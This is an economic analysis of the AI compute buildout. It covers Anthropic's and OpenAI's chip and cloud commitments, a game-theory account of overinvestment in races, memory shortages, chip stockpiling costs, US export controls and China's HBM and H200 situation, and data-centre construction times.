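Amodei's caution left Anthropic short of compute by the second quarter of 2026. He had told Patel that Anthropic had not bought enough to serve the full tenfold growth, but revenue then grew roughly that fast. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's share prospectus, puts revenue for the third quarter at $16.8 billion. That is a pace of $67 billion a year, above the higher of the two figures Amodei had mentioned in December. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes frequent outages at Anthropic, tighter limits on use, and attempts to save compute that accidentally made Claude Code worse, in one case for more than a month. OpenAI had signed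 up for data centres much more aggressively and had plenty of capacity coming. Amodei had complained in December of unnamed companies that were "YOLOing", or betting recklessly, and many listeners took him to mean OpenAI.

One good year doesn't prove that the larger order was wiser. Amodei was protecting Anthropic against slow growth, and that kind of protection always looks wasteful in a year when growth is fast. But the shortage does show that ordering too little has a real cost, Cu.

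Anthropic has since committed to much more. Reuters saw an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus and reported at least $518 billion of spending on compute over a decade. Anthropic must pay about 80% of that whether or not customers use the capacity, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that MarketWatch's estimate of $807 billion includes spending that Anthropic might never owe, and that the company redacted its own total from the public filing.

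On Reuters' figures, the unavoidable part averages about $41 billion a year. Revenue at the third quarter's pace would cover that, and Anthropic also had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, though the payments may be heavier in some years and the company has staff and other costs. These commitments are far smaller than the trillion-dollar order that Amodei had ruled out. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning to investors that slow growth could lead it to default, because many of its infrastructure costs are fixed while it charges customers mostly by use. Observer points out that Anthropic also depends on its suppliers. If the data centres open late, the company could be unable to serve demand that it had forecast correctly.

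Cloud companies such as Google and Amazon take less risk when an AI company commits to paying for capacity before they build it. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion regardless of how much capacity it uses, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. A cloud company with such a commitment can build without its own forecast of superintelligence, but it still bears the risk that the AI company can't pay.

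### What a race adds

If several companies think that one of them will win most of the market, each may spend more than it would if they could agree on a limit. Suppose two companies are each considering ten extra gigawatts of compute at $110 billion a year, and customers will spend $300 billion a year on AI regardless. If only one company expands, it will have the better AI and take the whole market. Otherwise, the two will split the market equally. The table shows what each company has left a year after paying for any new compute, in billions of dollars, with company A first.

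| | B does not expand | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| A does not expand | 150, 150 | 0, 190 |
| A expands | 190, 0 | 40, 40 |

A does better by expanding whatever B does. If B holds back, expanding gets A $190 billion instead of $150 billion, and if B expands, expanding gets A $40 billion instead of nothing. The same is true for B, so both expand, and each ends up with $40 billion when it could have had $150 billion if both had held back. Together they spend $220 billion a year, and neither gains an advantage over the other.

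Under the ordering rule, a company in a race loses $60 billion for each gigawatt it lacks, instead of $30 billion. Its rival gains the extra $30 billion, so two companies acting together would ignore that amount and buy capacity only when the chance of needing it is above 27%. Companies acting separately will also buy when the chance is between 15% and 27%. The 20% chance in the delayed forecast falls in this range, so the race could keep orders going after the forecast that first justified them has slipped.

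Mint's opinion article *AI boom* predicts overinvestment for this reason. Many companies are competing to finish first, and the article predicts that only two or three will succeed. The prediction is weaker if the market is still growing. If the companies' expansion doubled customer spending from $300 billion to $600 billion, each would be left with $190 billion and the new capacity would have paid for itself. Anthropic was short of compute for much of 2026, so at least some of the recent orders were for customers who were already waiting.

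Orders can also rise in a race without anyone changing their mind about AI. When one company announces a large data centre, its rivals have more to lose by falling behind, so their thresholds fall. They may then order more, which puts the same pressure on the first company. So an outsider who sees orders double can't conclude that the buyers now expect superintelligence sooner.

When Patel suggested that Anthropic would need a trillion dollars of compute if a competitor was buying that much, Amodei agreed only in part, saying there would be some gain but the competitor might go bankrupt first. The prospectus puts more emphasis on the threat from rivals. According to thezvi, it presents AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan and claims that Anthropic will lose to its competitors without such AI.

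If that is right, a company like Anthropic could fail by ordering too little as well as by ordering too much. Suppose a large order would bankrupt the company if the AI came late, but without it the company would certainly lose to its rivals if the AI came on time. Either mistake would then mean losing the whole company, so p* is 50%. Competition is a reason to buy when the early date is unlikely only for companies that could survive being wrong, such as Meta and Google. A smaller company has to think the early date more likely than not before it places an order of that size.

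### How much a whole economy should spend

Some economists and AI researchers have asked what level of AI investment would be best for society. The most detailed attempt to answer this is *GATE* (2025), a model from the research group Epoch AI that simulates the economy as AI takes over more of its work. Investment buys chips and funds research into better hardware and algorithms, which together increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and do more of each. Output rises, and some of it is reinvested in AI. In the model, building very quickly costs more, and users can change assumptions such as how much effective compute full automation would take.

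In the model, an imaginary central planner makes all the decisions. It divides output between current consumption and investment in AI or other capital to maximize the total value of present and future consumption. In the basic version, the planner has perfect foresight and knows how much compute each step of automation will need, so it runs no risk of building too much or too little capacity. The model's optimal level of investment is therefore the level that would be best if everyone already knew the timeline.

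Epoch provides an optional version of GATE in which investors are uncertain how much compute automation requires and revise their beliefs as they see results. Epoch expects this uncertainty to make investment more moderate, whereas under the ordering rule a company with a 27% threshold buys more than it will probably need. The results presumably differ because GATE's planner can invest gradually and learn as it goes, while the company has to commit to the whole amount a year or two in advance.

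*GATE* lists several simplifications that could bias its results. The model leaves out the supply of training data, so it will overestimate what more compute can achieve if data runs short. It treats human work as a fixed list of tasks, with no new kinds of job appearing as AI takes over old ones. It also represents progress in algorithms as a single multiplier on compute, though some methods may help large models more than small ones.

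A planner also has no competitors, can't go bankrupt, and counts benefits that no AI company could charge for. If AI cured a disease, patients would receive much of the value. Suppose a missing gigawatt would cost society $100 billion a year, and its owner could have collected $30 billion of that. The planner should build it if the chance of needing it is above 10%, but the company should still wait until the chance is 27%. Companies also can't collect the full value of their research, because others copy good ideas. Epoch allows for this with another option, in which the planner ignores part of the benefit of research and so invests too little. These effects reduce companies' investment while the race increases it, and GATE can't show which is stronger because it has no competing companies.

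## How AI companies buy and stockpile chips in advance

A company that orders another gigawatt of AI chips depends on several suppliers, because each chip passes through factories owned by different companies. Any of those factories may be full, so buyers reserve capacity at more than one stage, sometimes years before they need it.

### From wafer to working rack

Companies need a building before they can install chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026) that customers often have to secure land, power and an empty building two or three years ahead.

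The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC takes several months to make processors on wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many chips. Meanwhile SK hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking chips of DRAM, the working memory that laptops and phones also use. TSMC or a specialist such as Amkor then mounts the processor and its memory on a base, or substrate, a stage called advanced packaging. Companies such as Foxconn and Quanta build these packages into servers and racks, which the buyer installs. A shortage at any stage holds up everything after it, so a company can't use extra processors without memory for them.

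A rough estimate from Nvidia's accounts is that parts and unfinished products spend a little over three months in its inventory, on top of the time its suppliers need. The company held $32 billion of inventory at the end of July 2026, and the products it sold in the next three months cost about $29 billion to make. Installation is faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, large cloud companies got Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, working in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous one.

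Buyers reserve capacity mostly for wafers, memory, substrates and packaging, because factories for these are slow and expensive to expand. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* reports that Nvidia's packaging agreements with Amkor total nearly $3 billion, and that the substrate maker Kinsus will raise the capacity it sets aside for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present level. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, has said the company might pay suppliers in advance or otherwise help them expand sooner.

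### What Nvidia has already ordered

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion at the end of April 2026 to $279 billion at the end of July and $390 billion on 25 October. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27* quotes Kress as saying that the first increase was "primarily for memory procurement". Nvidia attributed the second mainly to memory contracts lasting several years, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026).

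Of the $390 billion, $203 billion falls in Nvidia's fiscal 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75% that year, to around $740 billion, with 72–73% left after the cost of making its products. That cost would be a little over $200 billion, so Nvidia has already ordered about as much as it expects to need.

Companies that change their minds about when superintelligence will arrive have little room to increase the supply of chips at short notice. In August Nvidia expected 70% growth in fiscal 2028, and said that its customers' forecasts implied 100%. Three months of looking for extra capacity helped raise Nvidia's expected growth to 75%, which is only 3% more revenue. A company persuaded in November 2026 that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive in 2027 could still outbid other buyers or rent existing chips, but it could do little to increase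 the total number of Nvidia chips available in 2027. The 100% figure may overstate demand, since buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need.

Most of these purchases are forward commitments, which are contracts for chips or parts that haven't been made yet, though newspapers often call them stockpiling. A company has a stockpile only when it owns finished chips that it isn't using. The chips may have arrived before the data centre had power, or the company may be keeping them because it expects that it won't be able to buy more. Nvidia wasn't holding most of its $32 billion of inventory for either reason. It had built up the inventory to launch Vera Rubin and was about to sell it.

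### What OpenAI has agreed to buy

In September 2025 Nvidia said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in a deal giving OpenAI more than 10 gigawatts of computing capacity (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ropes in Samsung, SK Hynix to source memory chips for Stargate*). By August 2026 Nvidia put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts. Nvidia earns about $40 billion per gigawatt of Vera Rubin equipment, so 12 gigawatts of that generation would bring in about $480 billion. But Nvidia hasn't said how much of those 12 gigawatts OpenAI has firmly agreed to buy.

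OpenAI will lease a campus in Ohio with nine buildings and about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity for 20 years, and will fill it almost entirely with Nvidia equipment. Nvidia has guaranteed the leases, and each guarantee takes effect when a building is ready for use. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to take effect in fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028, so these chips would arrive too late to contribute to a superintelligence in 2027.

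OpenAI has an agreement with the chip designer Broadcom for 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's own processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*. The first, Jalapeño, runs finished models. It went from initial design to handover for manufacturing in nine months, and OpenAI planned to start installing it at the end of 2026, according to the Russian-language article *Сэм Альтман провёл переговоры с Samsung, SK hynix и TSMC* (2026).

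Designing its own chip makes OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia, but it still has to queue for wafers and memory. Business Day's *Samsung Electronics to supply HBM4 chips for OpenAI’s first in-house AI processor* (2026) relays a Korean newspaper report that Samsung would supply up to 800 million gigabits of HBM for the chip in the second half of 2026. If each of the 12 layers in a stack holds 24 gigabits, that is about 2.8 million stacks, enough for roughly 350,000 processors with eight stacks each. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and Samsung declined to comment.

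### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic mostly leases chips or rents capacity from other companies. Its prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, gives far more detail than OpenAI has published, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the contracts. TPUs are Google's own AI processors, which Broadcom helps make.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic cancel? |
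|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPUs) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some capacity already running | Only after a default |
| Google (TPUs) | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Google and others (TPUs) | $125–150 billion, estimated | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
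| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for a broken contract or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda can't secure its building in time |
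| AMD | Probably over $20 billion | From 2027 | Only if AMD breaks the contract |

Many of these contracts grew out of much smaller ones. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million TPUs, which would give it more than a gigawatt of capacity by the end of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic announces massive AI chip deal with Google*. In April 2026 it arranged for about 3.5 gigawatts more between 2027 and 2031, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude the Broadcom leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later.

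Some amounts rose between versions of the prospectus. The confidential draft described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* listed up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, and $31.4 billion for Microsoft. The public version adds $36 billion for SpaceXAI and $13.5 billion for Microsoft.

Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and pays more per unit when it runs short and has to rent at short notice. Its contract with SpaceXAI gave it a large amount of existing compute. The contract began with Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, at $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. According to Second Thoughts, xAI had built the site in record time but couldn't make use of it. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end, so Anthropic could lose this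 capacity quickly.

### How early orders made memory expensive

In October 2025 OpenAI announced memory agreements with Samsung and SK hynix. These were letters of intent, which normally don't oblige anyone to buy or sell. OpenAI's *Samsung and SK join Stargate* gives a target of 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. That may be about 40% of world output, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40 percent of global DRAM*. IEEE ComSoc put the value of the agreements at more than 100 trillion won, or $71 billion, over four years. A year later, OpenAI's staff were in South Korea, still discussing quantities and contract terms.

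A few large reservations can raise the price for everyone else because memory makers can't quickly produce more. Suppose they make 100 units a year, of which AI companies buy 20 and all other customers buy 80. If the AI companies reserve 40 units for the following year, that leaves 60 for the other customers, a quarter less than before. If a price rise of 10% would normally cut their purchases by about 5%, the price has to rise by about 78% to cut them to 60. These customers may also start reserving early, which leaves even less for anyone who buys as needed.

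Second Thoughts cites an analyst's forecast that AI would use most of the world's DRAM manufacturing capacity in 2026 and 69% of it in 2027, and adds that laptops and phones were already becoming more expensive. The research firm TrendForce expects the average price of HBM to be 121% higher in 2027 than in 2026, partly because buyers are moving to a more expensive generation. Kress told investors that the AI buildout was responsible for much of the memory shortage.

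AI companies can outbid most other customers for memory. Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so it could pay much more for memory and still come out ahead, whereas a maker of cheap phones has to raise its prices or sell fewer phones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended the shift of memory to data centres as more efficient. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman meets with Samsung leadership to secure more RAM* quotes him calling it "quite terrible" that memory in personal computers so often sits underused. He is right that data centres can use memory more intensively, but that does little to help people who need a laptop.

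Nvidia's commitments grew by $271 billion in six months, mostly for memory. That is almost four times the estimated value of OpenAI's agreements, and Nvidia's commitments are contracts while OpenAI's are letters of intent, so OpenAI's agreements are not the main cause of the shortage. Nvidia is also paying the higher prices. It expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, to fall from about 75% to 71–72% at the end of fiscal 2027. It plans to raise its own prices in response, so AI companies will bear some of the cost of a shortage they helped to cause.

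### What it costs to keep a chip in a box

Memory buyers have good reasons to reserve supply early, but keeping finished AI chips unused is usually a bad idea. An unused chip earns nothing and loses value as better ones come out.

A company that won't need an H100 for another year can either buy it now and store it or wait. The chip and its share of the servers and network cost $40,000, using the earlier round figure. If the company borrows that money at 8%, a year's interest brings the total to $43,200. Buying now saves money only if the same computing capacity would cost more than that a year from now.

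| Price of the same capacity in a year | Cost of waiting to buy | Cost of buying now and storing | Result of storing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% lower | $28,000 | $43,200 | Loses $15,200 |
| Unchanged | $40,000 | $43,200 | Loses $3,200 |
| 20% higher | $48,000 | $43,200 | Saves $4,800 |

Storing the chip pays if the price rises by more than 8%. It can also pay when prices fall, if the company fears that chips will be unavailable later. In the earlier example, a missing gigawatt cost an AI company $30 billion a year, or about $42,000 for each of its 710,000 chips. A $15,200 loss on storage is therefore justified only if the company thinks there is at least a 36% chance that it won't be able to get the chip when it needs it.

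All this assumes that the company will have the space and power to run the chip. If it lacks power, a stockpile of old chips may be worth very little even after the power arrives. Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin does 30 times as much work per megawatt as the system before it. If the real advantage is only threefold, and a megawatt of stored chips earns $10 million a year, then over four years the stored chips would earn $40 million. A megawatt of new equipment would earn $120 million, or $80 million after subtracting its $40 million cost. The company would do better to sell the old chips for whatever it could get and use the power for new ones, even though it had already paid for the old ones.

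In 2026 old chips held their value much better than these examples assume. According to Second Thoughts, rents for H100s, a four-year-old design, had been falling but then began to rise sharply because demand was high enough to fill every available chip. This is a weak reason to store chips, because owners could collect the higher rent only on H100s that were installed. Anyone worried about a future shortage can buy chips early, run them, rent out what they don't need and take the capacity back later. Buyers who might lose access to the market altogether, such as Chinese companies subject to American export controls, have a stronger reason to store chips.

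Most idle chips outside China are probably waiting for a building or a power connection, and their number is hard to estimate. Nvidia says its compute is "fully utilized across every cloud we serve", but it has an obvious interest in saying so, and the statement seems to cover only chips in working data centres. The rise in H100 rental prices is better evidence that few installed chips stood idle in 2026, but it is also little help in estimating how many chips are still waiting to be installed.

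### Shortage or superintelligence

Buyers and sellers mostly explain these orders by pointing to customer demand, a reason that doesn't depend on superintelligence arriving by any particular date. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, justified the October 2025 Google deal by citing "exponentially growing demand" for Claude. The draft prospectus said that demand for advanced AI would probably exceed supply and that its growth would depend mainly on how much compute was available. Huang argued that an AI agent needs perhaps 15 to 100 times as much compute as a person using a model directly.

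Anthropic's use of its compute suggests that it is investing for the longer term. In the first half of 2026, it spent at most 27% of its $8.9 billion compute bill on serving customers and at least two-thirds on training, research and its own use of Claude, even though customers wanted more than it could supply. A company that cared only about that year's revenue would presumably have used more of its chips to serve customers. This spending fits the prospectus's emphasis on AI that improves AI, but it also fits ordinary competition, because an AI company that stopped training new models would soon lose its customers to competitors that continued.

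Delivery dates don't show whether buyers expect superintelligence by 2027. A buyer confident of that date would care most about chips that arrive by then, and much of the capacity on order comes later, including the TPUs due from 2028 to 2031 and OpenAI's campus in Ohio. But Nvidia, at least, has little more to sell for 2027, so even a confident buyer would have had to accept later delivery. The clearest documented link between superintelligence timelines and early buying is Zuckerberg's case to Meta's investors for building early.

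## Export controls and China's stockpiling of chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions reduce the number of chips China has now, but they give Chinese companies a reason to build their own chip industry, which could leave China with more chips later. The case for the policy therefore depends partly on when superintelligence will arrive. If the decisive years are 2026 to 2028, keeping chips out of China now matters more than any additional chips China makes in the 2030s as a result.

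### Amodei's argument for controls

Amodei argued for export controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He thought AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips. He expected several American companies to have that many. If Chinese companies did too, both countries would have such AI, and he feared that China would put more of it to military use. If Chinese companies could not get enough chips, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. They might turn even a short lead into a lasting one, because AI can help to build better AI.

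Amodei expected Chinese-made chips to remain much worse than Nvidia's, so he considered well-enforced export controls the only thing that could stop China from getting millions of chips. He was writing just after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released models that came close to the best American ones at a lower cost. He argued that this did not undermine the controls, because the cost of training a given model falls every year anyway and companies spend the savings on training better models. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. He argued that smugglers might hide a trade of that size but would find it hard to hide one of $10 billion or $100 billion.

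Amodei's argument for export controls depends on the AI arriving early, because China's own chips have to stay inferior until then. If it arrived in 2040, Chinese factories might well be able to supply the millions of chips needed. Amodei runs a company that competes with DeepSeek, although he denied that the controls were a way to avoid competition.

### When the controls might backfire

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). He said the restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. Huang had an interest in selling more chips, but some American officials came to a similar view. In late 2025, they reasoned that selling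 older chips to China could slow its progress towards making its own while the United States kept the best ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. They point out that China wanted its own chip industry before the controls existed, and expect it to keep building one until it no longer needs foreign chips. On this view, Nvidia's sales would only help Chinese AI companies through the years before the new factories are ready.

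The table indicates roughly how late superintelligence would have to arrive for Huang's argument to hold. China once accounted for 13% of Nvidia's revenue, and the table assumes that without controls it would receive the same share of Nvidia's output, measured in H100-equivalents. It compares this with the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, using estimates from Epoch AI.

| Year | 13% of Nvidia's output | Huawei's output |
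|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 million | 0.9 million, partly with foreign memory |
| 2028 | 13 million | About 1 million, with Chinese memory alone |
| 2030 | 13 million, if Nvidia stops growing in 2028 | 12–18 million, on optimistic assumptions |

The assumption most favourable to Huang is that Huawei would produce nothing without the controls. Even then, the controls would leave China with far fewer chips in 2026 and 2028, and the two columns would be roughly equal only in 2030. China would need longer still to make up for the chips it had missed by then. Other Chinese chipmakers would bring that date forward somewhat, but on these figures the controls backfire only if the decisive AI arrives in the 2030s or later.

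A government doesn't know when superintelligence will arrive, so it has to weigh the possibilities. Suppose the controls would do as much good if superintelligence arrived by the end of 2030 as harm if it arrived later. They are then worth having if the chance that it arrives by then is above 50%. The invented forecaster who gave her milestone a 55% chance by that date would keep the controls, while the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, whose answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, would lift them. Lifting the controls later might not undo the harm, because China would keep the factories it had built.

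### Buying before the deadline

In the earlier example, storing an H100 for a year was worthwhile only if the buyer saw at least a 36% chance of being unable to get one later. A Chinese company that knows a ban is coming can put that chance near 100%. American officials often discuss a new control for months before publishing it, then give companies more time to comply. Buyers can use both periods to order as much as suppliers will sell them.

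The largest known rush was for HBM, the stacked memory that AI processors need. In August 2024, the Taipei Times (2024) reported that Chinese companies were stockpiling an older type from Samsung because they expected restrictions, and said the amount was hard to estimate. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the podcast ChinaTalk that the American government had signalled the export ban for nine months. The government published the rule on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and Kourabi's report estimates that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of HBM in those four weeks, of the 11.4 million it supplied directly. Other suppliers and routes bring the estimated total to 13 million, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors at eight stacks each.

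These figures are estimates from one research firm, SemiAnalysis. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* repeats the 7 million figure and values those stacks at over $1 billion, and Epoch AI puts the whole stockpile at more than 10 million stacks, but neither source is clearly independent of SemiAnalysis. A stockpile of roughly this size is plausible because Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, when Chinese companies produced very little HBM. A teardown of the Ascend 910C also found memory from Samsung and SK hynix.

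Huawei obtained at least 2.9 million dies, the bare chips that go into a finished processor, from TSMC in breach of the controls, rather than by buying them before a deadline. The analyst Lennart Heim also estimates about 3 million, according to 3DTested. Each 910C processor needs two dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for 1.45 million processors, close to the number that the stockpiled memory could supply. The teardown also found TSMC's dies in the 910C, which confirms where they came from but not how many Huawei obtained.

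Companies also placed large orders for Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip that they could still buy legally in early 2025. TechRider.ro's *The Information* relays a report, based on two unnamed people, of at least $16 billion in H20 orders in the first three months of the year, nearly as much as Nvidia's $17.1 billion of revenue from China and Hong Kong in its whole previous financial year. The United States later banned the H20 for a time, so many of the chips ordered may never have arrived. It is also unclear how much of this was stockpiling, since Reuters attributed a surge in H20 orders to demand for DeepSeek's low-cost models, and companies could have placed the same orders either to run those models or because they feared a ban.

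Chinese manufacturers have also stockpiled chipmaking equipment. Patel and Kourabi's team estimates that Huawei's spending on it rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer. CXMT, China's main memory maker, bought years' worth of machines in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it. Chinese companies had longer to buy from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, whose governments often copied American rules six months late or not at all. Many of the machines have been installed in working factories, so spending totals are a poor guide to how many are in storage.

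A chip factory can use each stack of memory only once, but it can run a chipmaking machine for years if it can get parts and materials. Stockpiled equipment would therefore be of little help to a Chinese company racing to build superintelligence in 2027, but it could help a great deal if the race were still going in 2032.

### How long the memory lasts

How long the HBM stockpile lasts depends on how many processors Huawei makes and how many of them work. The table is based on eight stacks per processor and no new supplies.

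| Stock | Working processors a year | Share that fail in packaging | Stock lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 million stacks | 800,000 | None | 24 months |
| 10 million stacks | 800,000 | None | 19 months |
| 13 million stacks | 800,000 | 30% | 17 months |
| 13 million stacks | 1.5 million | None | 13 months |

If Huawei had started using the stockpile in January 2025, it would have run out between early 2026 and the start of 2027. But Huawei used some of the memory in 2024, and other Chinese chip designers wanted it too. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of that year. Epoch AI projects that it will last through 2026, and that the remainder plus memory smuggled in 2025 would supply about 430,000 processors that year.

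Huawei made its stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) last longer by using slower, ordinary memory in about half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects it to produce in 2026. The chips with slower memory are suited to processing a user's request but are worse at generating the answer. Once the foreign HBM runs out, Huawei will depend mostly on Chinese HBM. Epoch AI thinks the 2026 supply of Chinese HBM is enough for about 240,000 Ascends. AI Frontiers gives a highly uncertain estimate that China's HBM output that year could supply about 600,000 AI chips across all Chinese designers.

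The stockpile mattered much more to Huawei, which could have made few of its best chips in 2025 without it, than it does to the balance between China and the United States. Notebookcheck rates a 910C at about half an H100, so 1.6 million 910Cs equal about 800,000 H100s. Nvidia produces that much computing power in 13 days at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026.

### The H200s waiting in Hong Kong

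In December 2025 Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers. A January rule limited Chinese sales to half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States, and required independent testing there. Chips passing through the country on their way to China also faced a 25% tariff.

By mid-May 2026 American officials had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) quotes a source who said the companies had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. In August 2025 Chinese officials had told companies to stop buying H20s, which left about 700,000 chips idle, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. A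 month later they ordered companies to cancel purchases of another Nvidia chip designed for China.

In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. The officials wanted companies to train models on these chips and run the finished models on Chinese ones. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China for the quarter ending on 25 October. On 17 November it said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them.

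An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, since the two chips have the same raw processing power and differ mainly in memory. The chips in Hong Kong therefore equal about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output. Chinese companies clearly want H200s, since the price of an eight-H200 server on China's unofficial market tripled in a year to more than $900,000. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that the three companies ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that is still legal to sell them. Nvidia may fill only 5–10% of these orders, so the companies may have asked for more than they need.

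Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries, and on 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop them. Under its new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more processing power than about 750 H100s provide. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Chinese companies can't store rented computing time, but they could hurry to finish training a model before the 90 days end in mid-February 2027 and keep the model.

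CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that, the same week, Trump suggested Nvidia might be able to sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones had replaced them. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 could accept this plan, because the chips would arrive too late to matter. If superintelligence takes longer, the plan offers Nvidia a way back into China, though Chinese chipmakers would first have two or three years to win its customers.

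### What the Chinese government seems to expect

A government that expected superintelligence in 2027 would presumably have let 600,000 useful chips into the country immediately. Reports mostly attribute the Chinese government's decisions to its wish to depend less on American technology. In 2025, it asked American negotiators to relax export controls on HBM, which would help Chinese companies make chips, but did not ask for more access to TSMC. These choices are what one would expect from leaders planning for a long competition.

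The evidence is indirect, however. Patel and colleagues suggest that refusing weak chips could be a bargaining tactic to get stronger ones. Reserving the scarce H200s for training also makes sense for a government that wants to build the most capable models soon. Chinese technology companies have a more ordinary reason to buy chips, which is to serve a growing number of users. They plan to use the many cards they ordered mainly to run finished models.

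The Chinese government's refusals weaken the American arguments both for and against selling chips to China, at least for older chips. If Chinese officials are keeping H200s out to protect Huawei, then allowing sales does little to slow Chinese chipmaking, which Huang hoped it would do, and a US ban would deny China few chips that it was willing to accept. The officials might find Blackwell chips harder to refuse, and they could change their minds about the H200 much faster than Huawei can expand. If they came to expect superintelligence in 2027, approving the chips already in Hong Kong would be one of the quickest ways for China to get more compute.

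## How fast data centres are built, against what the forecasts projected

A company with chips still needs a building with enough electricity to run them. The fastest builder so far went from bare land to a gigawatt in about 15 months, and others take two years or more. Aschenbrenner in 2024 and *AI 2027* in 2025 both projected the money, chips and power the buildout would require. So far the totals have mostly matched or exceeded those projections, though individual sites have opened late.

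### From cleared land to running chips

A builder first clears the land and arranges an electricity supply. Contractors build the shell, install cooling equipment and fill the halls with racks of chips. Engineers then commission the site by testing it under load and fixing what fails. Many of these steps overlap, so the opening date depends on whichever finishes last.

The first building at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI's Stargate programme began, took about 16 months. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, land clearing began at the end of May 2024, the first racks arrived in June 2025, and the building was probably in full operation by late September. Cleanview, a firm that tracks power and data-centre projects, reports in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that the developer started on the structure itself in September 2024. Preparing the ground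 therefore took roughly three months, constructing the building took nine, and installing and starting up about 50,000 Nvidia processors took three.

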